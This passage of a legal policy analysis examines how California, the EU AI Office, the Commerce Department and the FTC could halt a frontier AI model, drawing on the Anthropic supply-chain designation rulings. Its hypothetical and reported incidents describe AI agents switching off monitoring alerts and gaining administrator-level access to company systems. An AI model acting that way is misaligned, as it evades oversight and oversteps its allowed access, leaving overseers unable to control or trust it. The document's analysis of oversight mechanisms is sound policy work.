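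The federal ruling that sent Florida's case back to state court decided only which court should hear it, so OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides a particular claim or order.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, does not give companies a preemption defence, because an executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself displace state law. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers too burdensome. He also threatened some of those states' broadband funding and asked for a draft statute that would override state rules. A company fighting a halt in California might get the Justice Department's support, but the department would still need to persuade a judge that a statute,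 a valid regulation or the Constitution blocks the state.

### Two courts disagree about Anthropic

The nearest test of a federal measure against an AI developer is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

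| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
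| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Neither designation stopped the public from using Claude, but a company would make many of the same arguments against a federal order to take a model offline.

The two courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the Pentagon had harmed the company, but they disagreed about why it had done so. Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied on the Pentagon's own memo, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and still received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted only when talks over the contract failed.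 Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion at length.

A company could argue that officials halted its model in retaliation. Officials would have a good answer if they had acted after a dated and specific insider report. If they had also posted angrily about the company's politics, that answer would be weaker.

Lin's ruling on the breadth of the ban may be the most useful to a developer facing a halt. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that he had no authority for such a broad order, and Lin found it unlawful. The government's power over its own purchases does not easily extend to cutting a company off from private customers.

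The D.C. Circuit also read section 4713 broadly in holding that training restrictions into Claude could count as "manipulating" the product, even without a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off customers who don't pay. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant to stop sabotage and deception, not safety restrictions that a US company openly builds into its product. Her reading fits the surrounding words of the statute better, but it isn't currently the law.

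The litigation also suggests how a court might respond to a request to pause a federal measure. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the financial risk to one company less important than leaving military decisions to the Pentagon during a war. Halting a model used by millions would harm customers as well as the company, which might make a court more willing to suspend the halt.

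Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public. The section 4713 designation remains in force, while a permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*).

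### Notice, reasons and a chance to reply

The Constitution requires due process before a government takes away a company's liberty or property. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the government's reasons for acting without them.

Lin held that the government must normally tell the company what it plans to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing. Officials can skip these steps if they have a specific reason for urgency, but a general appeal to national security is not enough.

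The facts of the case show why the steps matter. A Pentagon official had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. An authority could make a similar mistake with an insider's report, for example if the employee misread a test or didn't know that engineers had since fixed the problem.

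The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company could respond after the Pentagon had acted, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon delay notice for an urgent national security interest, as long as it gives notice as soon as practicable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the danger, so it could have used Lin's reasoning against the June export-control order. The government would have cited the D.C. Circuit. The imminent release of a dangerous model is a fairly good reason to act before hearing from the company, but only if the evidence shows that serious harm could follow quickly. Once the model is offline, making the company wait weeks for the reasons is harder to justify.

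When an authority asks a judge for a halt, the company normally gets to respond in court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the company, but only if sworn facts show an immediate danger. The order lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it.

### How much is an insider's word worth?

If an engineer tells an attorney general that a colleague saw a model copy itself to an outside server, the company would object that the engineer did not see this happen and that the company cannot question the absent colleague.

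That objection might not keep the statement out of federal court. The Supreme Court said in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that judges usually decide preliminary injunctions on less complete evidence than they need at trial, and many federal courts consider second-hand accounts at this stage. A judge would still give the engineer's account little weight unless something supported it, such as the server's log. California's state courts generally expect statements from people with first-hand knowledge, so the attorney general would do better to find the colleague.

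Agencies have more freedom than courts to rely on second-hand evidence. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court let a federal agency rely on written medical reports even though the doctors who wrote them had not testified. An agency with its own power to halt a model could therefore start from a second-hand report, although a court reviewing the order would look for signs that the report was reliable.

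If the source is anonymous, the company will argue that it cannot answer the accusations without knowing who made them. The authority can instead rely on the company's own records, or ask the judge to disclose the name only to the company's outside lawyers.

The company might also argue that the employee stole the documents. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let the government use papers that private individuals had stolen, because officials had taken no part in the theft. If an official asks an employee to copy more files, the government could lose the right to use them, since the employee might then count as its agent.

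If an insider hands over emails in which managers ask the company's lawyers for advice, the company could demand them back and ask the judge to remove government lawyers who had read them. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), the California Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had used an opponent's confidential legal notes. Investigators should therefore have someone outside the case sort an insider's files before the government's lawyers read them.

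Trade secrets are a weaker defence. A judge can close part of the hearing, seal documents and restrict who sees them, so a company can rarely keep evidence out of court altogether by calling it secret. These measures can also help the state, because a detailed account of how a model helps build a weapon should not be in a public file.

### Export-control orders are harder to challenge

A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and a judge can cancel the decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Anthropic used the APA to win in California. It could not have used the APA in the same way against the June order, because section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the APA's rules on public comment and court review.

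A company can still claim that the Commerce Department acted completely outside its powers, but the test is very strict. The Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing company argued that the department could not use export controls against it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because the company had not shown that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

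Anthropic could have lost in court in June even if it had the better reading of export law. The strongest point for that reading is that using a model remotely is not an export, but this rests on definitions and the department's past advice, neither of which clearly forbids the order. Anthropic might have had a better argument if the department skipped a review that section 4817 required.

A company could also bring constitutional claims, even where a statute limits judicial review, because courts do not assume that Congress has barred such claims unless it clearly says so. The best precedent for a company is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). The President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was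 still entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but did not rule that the company could keep the projects.

Clauses that seem to rule out court review may also be narrower than they look. Lawfare argued that the one in section 3252, the statute in Anthropic's California case, might cover only the Pentagon's decision to keep information secret, not the designation. Lin did review the designation. Export law's exemption from court review is more direct, though. A company would also be unwise to ignore an order while challenging it in court, since disobedience can be a crime.

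### Asking EU judges to suspend a measure

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission measure within about two months of being notified of it. The developer must show that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers.

The Commission might argue that a court cannot annul a "request" to withdraw a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, because EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. The developer should be able to rebut this easily by pointing to the fine for ignoring such a request.

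A company's best case would be against an emergency ban under the Commission's procedural rules, since the AI Act does not clearly authorize such a ban. Article 277 of the treaty lets the company contest those rules when it challenges a decision based on them, even if the deadline for challenging the rules directly has passed. The company would find it harder to dispute the danger itself, because EU judges check the facts and the reasoning but usually leave complex technical judgments to the Commission unless it has made an obvious error. Judges have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

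Going to court does not suspend the measure, and a judgment often takes more than a year. The developer would therefore also ask the court's president for a suspension, who would apply three tests:

- the developer has a serious legal argument;
- it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment;
- its interest in a suspension outweighs the public interest in applying the measure at once.

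In an emergency, the president can suspend a measure provisionally before hearing the Commission.

Many companies fail the second test because EU judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable. In December 2004, the court's president refused to suspend an order that made Microsoft share technical information with competitors and sell a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft had to comply while the case continued, and in 2007 it lost on the main issues. A large American developer would probably struggle to show that losing European sales for a year threatened its survival, but a small one that sold mainly in Europe would have a better chance.

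A court may refuse to suspend a halt even if the company shows that it would suffer irreparable harm. Amazon asked the court to suspend its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish information about the advertisements on its site. In March 2024, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but refused the suspension because delay could harm the public interests behind the law. If the public interest in information about advertising could outweigh Amazon's losses, a developer would find it very hard to overcome credible evidence that its model might help cause mass casualties.

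## What could each authority do if a report arrived ten days before a release?

In this hypothetical case, a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer in San Francisco sends an authority documents about a new model on a Monday, day 0. The documents show that agents running on the model have been switching off monitoring alerts during ordinary coding work, and that managers have known for three weeks. The company has said in its published framework that it will not release a model that can evade its monitoring. Employees have used the model for six weeks. According to an email, the company plans to launch it worldwide as a hosted service on Thursday of the following week, day 10.

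OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts, and the California Attorney General's Office alleges that swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A model that evades monitoring can therefore do damage before its release, and an order that blocked only the launch would leave it running inside the company.

### The California Attorney General

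The Attorney General could write to the company the same day and ask it to postpone the launch. But a letter would give the company more than a week to weaken its framework, so investigators should save a dated copy first. A subpoena would probably be too slow. The state was still complaining about OpenAI's answers seven weeks after serving it with one, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

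The earliest binding order to stop the release would be a temporary restraining order under the Unfair Competition Law. California's court rules normally require the state to notify the company by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. If the state's lawyers worked through Monday night, they could give notice on Tuesday and have an order on Wednesday, day 2. If the judge issued the order without hearing from the company, the court would have to hold a hearing on a longer injunction within 15 days, or 22 with good cause. The order could therefore still be in force on day 10.

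No state is publicly known to have obtained such an order against an AI developer, and the cases so far have taken much longer than ten days. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Florida's September request had no public ruling more than two months later.

To get the order, the state would have to show that the launch would probably violate the framework and persuade the judge that such a violation can support an injunction. The evaluator would need to explain the logs in a sworn statement. According to CyberScoop, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A missing alert might only mean that the monitoring system made a mistake, so the evaluator should show what the agent did to suppress the alert.

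The company may also have broken SB 53 already. If the evasion was a critical safety incident, the company's report to the Office of Emergency Services was due six days before the evaluator came forward. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply, because the agents were doing ordinary work. The state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A judge could order the company to file the report, but filing it would not delay the launch.

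If the state did not stop the release by day 10, it could still ask a judge to order the model offline until the company met its own conditions. It could also seek penalties under SB 53. By then, the company could point to customers who had started to rely on the model.

### The AI Office

The evaluator could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool on the same Monday, but SB 53 does not list the Office as a recipient of protected reports. The evaluator also could not count on California to pass the documents on, because the text of the act in AGORA does not list foreign authorities among the bodies to which the Attorney General may forward a report.

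The Office usually starts by requesting information, and the answers would probably arrive after the launch. The Commission waited 18 days for OpenAI and Anthropic to answer its questions of 6 November.

An ordinary restriction or withdrawal would come too late because, even if the Commission notified the company on day 0, the company's ten working days to respond would end on day 14, four days after the launch. An emergency order could come sooner because the procedural rules set no minimum wait for one. But the Commission has not publicly issued one against an AI model, so there is no precedent for estimating how many days it would take. The closest European examples are Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which took ten and two days respectively, under a law with much simpler conditions for acting.

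To issue an emergency order, the Commission must show an urgent risk and an apparent infringement. The company's framework would help it show both, because under that framework a model like this one is too dangerous to release. The company could dispute the emergency power itself and also argue that the AI Act does not yet apply to a model that has not reached the market. The launch email weakens the second argument because it shows that the company plans to offer the model in the EU.

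That reply fails completely on day 10. The Commission would therefore have a stronger legal case if it missed the deadline, even though Europeans would already be using the model. On launch day, it could request that the company withdraw the model from the EU market and, if the danger was urgent enough, do so before hearing from the company.

### The Commerce Department

Judging by one past case, the Commerce Department could act within about a day. Amazon's chief executive raised the Fable 5 jailbreak with the White House on a Thursday, and both Anthropic models were offline by Friday night. At that speed, a letter requiring an export licence could reach the company on Tuesday, day 1.

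This is only one case, and Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. An evaluator would also lack the access to senior officials that Amazon's chief executive had, though California could forward the report to the federal government.

The Commerce Department could start by sending a letter, without first having to prove anything to a judge. Its June letter to Anthropic did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

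Evasion of monitoring alone would give the department weak grounds to act under export law. An evaluator who also has test results showing that the model could help a foreign intelligence service break into computer networks should put those results at the top of the report.

Such a letter would probably force the company to postpone the launch, and foreign employees would have to stop using the model at once. American employees could keep using it, and the agents that had been switching off the alerts could keep running.

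Failing to act before the release would matter less for the Commerce Department than for the other authorities, because its June order took down models that were already on the market (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The company in the invented case might repeat Anthropic's objection that such a strict standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The objection would be weaker here, because the company's own framework forbids the release.

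### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC could begin by demanding documents, but this would use up most of the ten days. The agency had announced no legal action three weeks after its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its commissioners could instead vote to go straight to a federal judge with the evaluator's documents.

Section 13(b) requires notice to the company before a temporary order but sets no minimum wait. A judge who grants the order can give the FTC up to 20 days to file its own administrative complaint, so the agency would not need a finished case by day 10. The speed of the FTC's cases against scams suggests an order in the first week is possible, but no case against an AI developer confirms this.

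The framework is a public promise that the company has kept so far, so to prove deception the FTC would have to use the launch email to show that the company was about to break it. The company could respond by withdrawing the promise and keeping the launch date.

To delay the launch itself, the FTC would need evidence that the model was likely to cause substantial injury. It could cite incidents at other companies. *Irreplaceable Education Fund* describes an agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and others that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. These incidents show that uncontrolled agents can affect strangers, but they caused too little damage to easily justify stopping a whole product.

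After the release on day 10, the FTC could sue over the company's broken promise and ask for an order requiring independent checks, but it usually could not ask for a penalty.

### If the company never plans to release the model

Without a launch, California can't rely on the framework's rule about releases, but it can still rely on the overdue incident report. If the framework also requires a safety review before employees use a model extensively, and the company skipped that review, the Attorney General could ask for an order against internal use. The state could still get a hearing on day 2, although the judge might ask why a practice that began six weeks ago is now an emergency.

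The AI Office would first have to establish that the AI Act covers internal use. The Commission could then ask the company to cut the model's access to its monitoring software, but only after an evaluation. There is no completed case from which to estimate how long that would take.

The Commerce Department could act as quickly as before, but it could again bar only foreign employees from the model.

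The FTC could act only if the company had made a misleading public claim about how it handles its internal models, like the claims California accuses OpenAI of making about its tests. A judge would be more likely to order the company to correct the claim than to stop using the model.

### If the reporter is not a covered employee

If the documents came from an engineer who builds coding tools and has no responsibility for critical safety incidents, all four authorities would have the same powers and deadlines, but the engineer would have less protection.

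Section 1102.5 would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation. The overdue incident report may count as one, but it is less certain that the launch would, because it has not happened yet. The engineer should therefore start with the overdue report and then explain why the launch is dangerous.

The engineer might also have read the logs without taking part in the work that produced them. California would then have to find someone with first-hand knowledge, perhaps the evaluator, before going to court. That could easily take several of the ten days. The Commerce Department could act on the documents alone, but it would still have to decide whether to trust them.

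### If the company plans to publish the weights

Any order to keep the model from the public would have to take effect by day 10, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

If the company planned to publish the model's files, that would help California and the FTC in court, because a judge would weigh a delay of a few weeks against a release that no later order could undo. But the company would have a better free-speech argument, because publishing files is closer than running a chatbot to the publication of encryption code at issue in Daniel Bernstein's case.

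The AI Office would need to use its disputed emergency power, because the ordinary procedure could not finish before day 14. If it failed to act before the launch, it could still fine the company and order it to take down its own download page.

The Commerce Department would have a stronger legal case than it had in June, because export law fits weights better than remote use. It would lose that advantage once the files went online and the company could invoke the exemption for widely available software.

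### The authorities compared

The table includes the other authorities covered above and shows the legal position in early December 2026. "Before harm" means that the authority can act before anyone is injured, though it may still need a violation to do so.

| Authority | Strongest order | Who issues it | Before or after harm | Reaches internal use? | Used on a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
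| California Attorney General, under SB 53 alone | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A court | Either, but only after a violation | Yes, as a penalty for broken duties | No public case |
| California Attorney General, under general law | Injunction | A court | Either | Possibly | Requested against OpenAI, no ruling |
| Other state attorneys general | Injunction | A court | Either | Possibly | Florida asked for a halt to development, no public ruling |
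| AI Office | Request to withdraw or recall, backed by a fine; emergency ban on disputed authority | The European Commission | Either | Doubtful | No, only requests for information |
| National data-protection authorities in the EU | Ban on processing personal data | The authority; in Ireland's Grok case, a court | Either | Only where the use involves personal data | Italy blocked the ChatGPT and DeepSeek services |
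| Commerce Department | Licence requirement for foreign access | The department | Either | Foreign employees only | Yes, in June 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Injunction | A federal court | Either | Doubtful | No |
| The President, under emergency laws | Ban on foreign-linked transactions, or control of computing power | The President | Either | Possibly, by cutting off computing power | No known halt |
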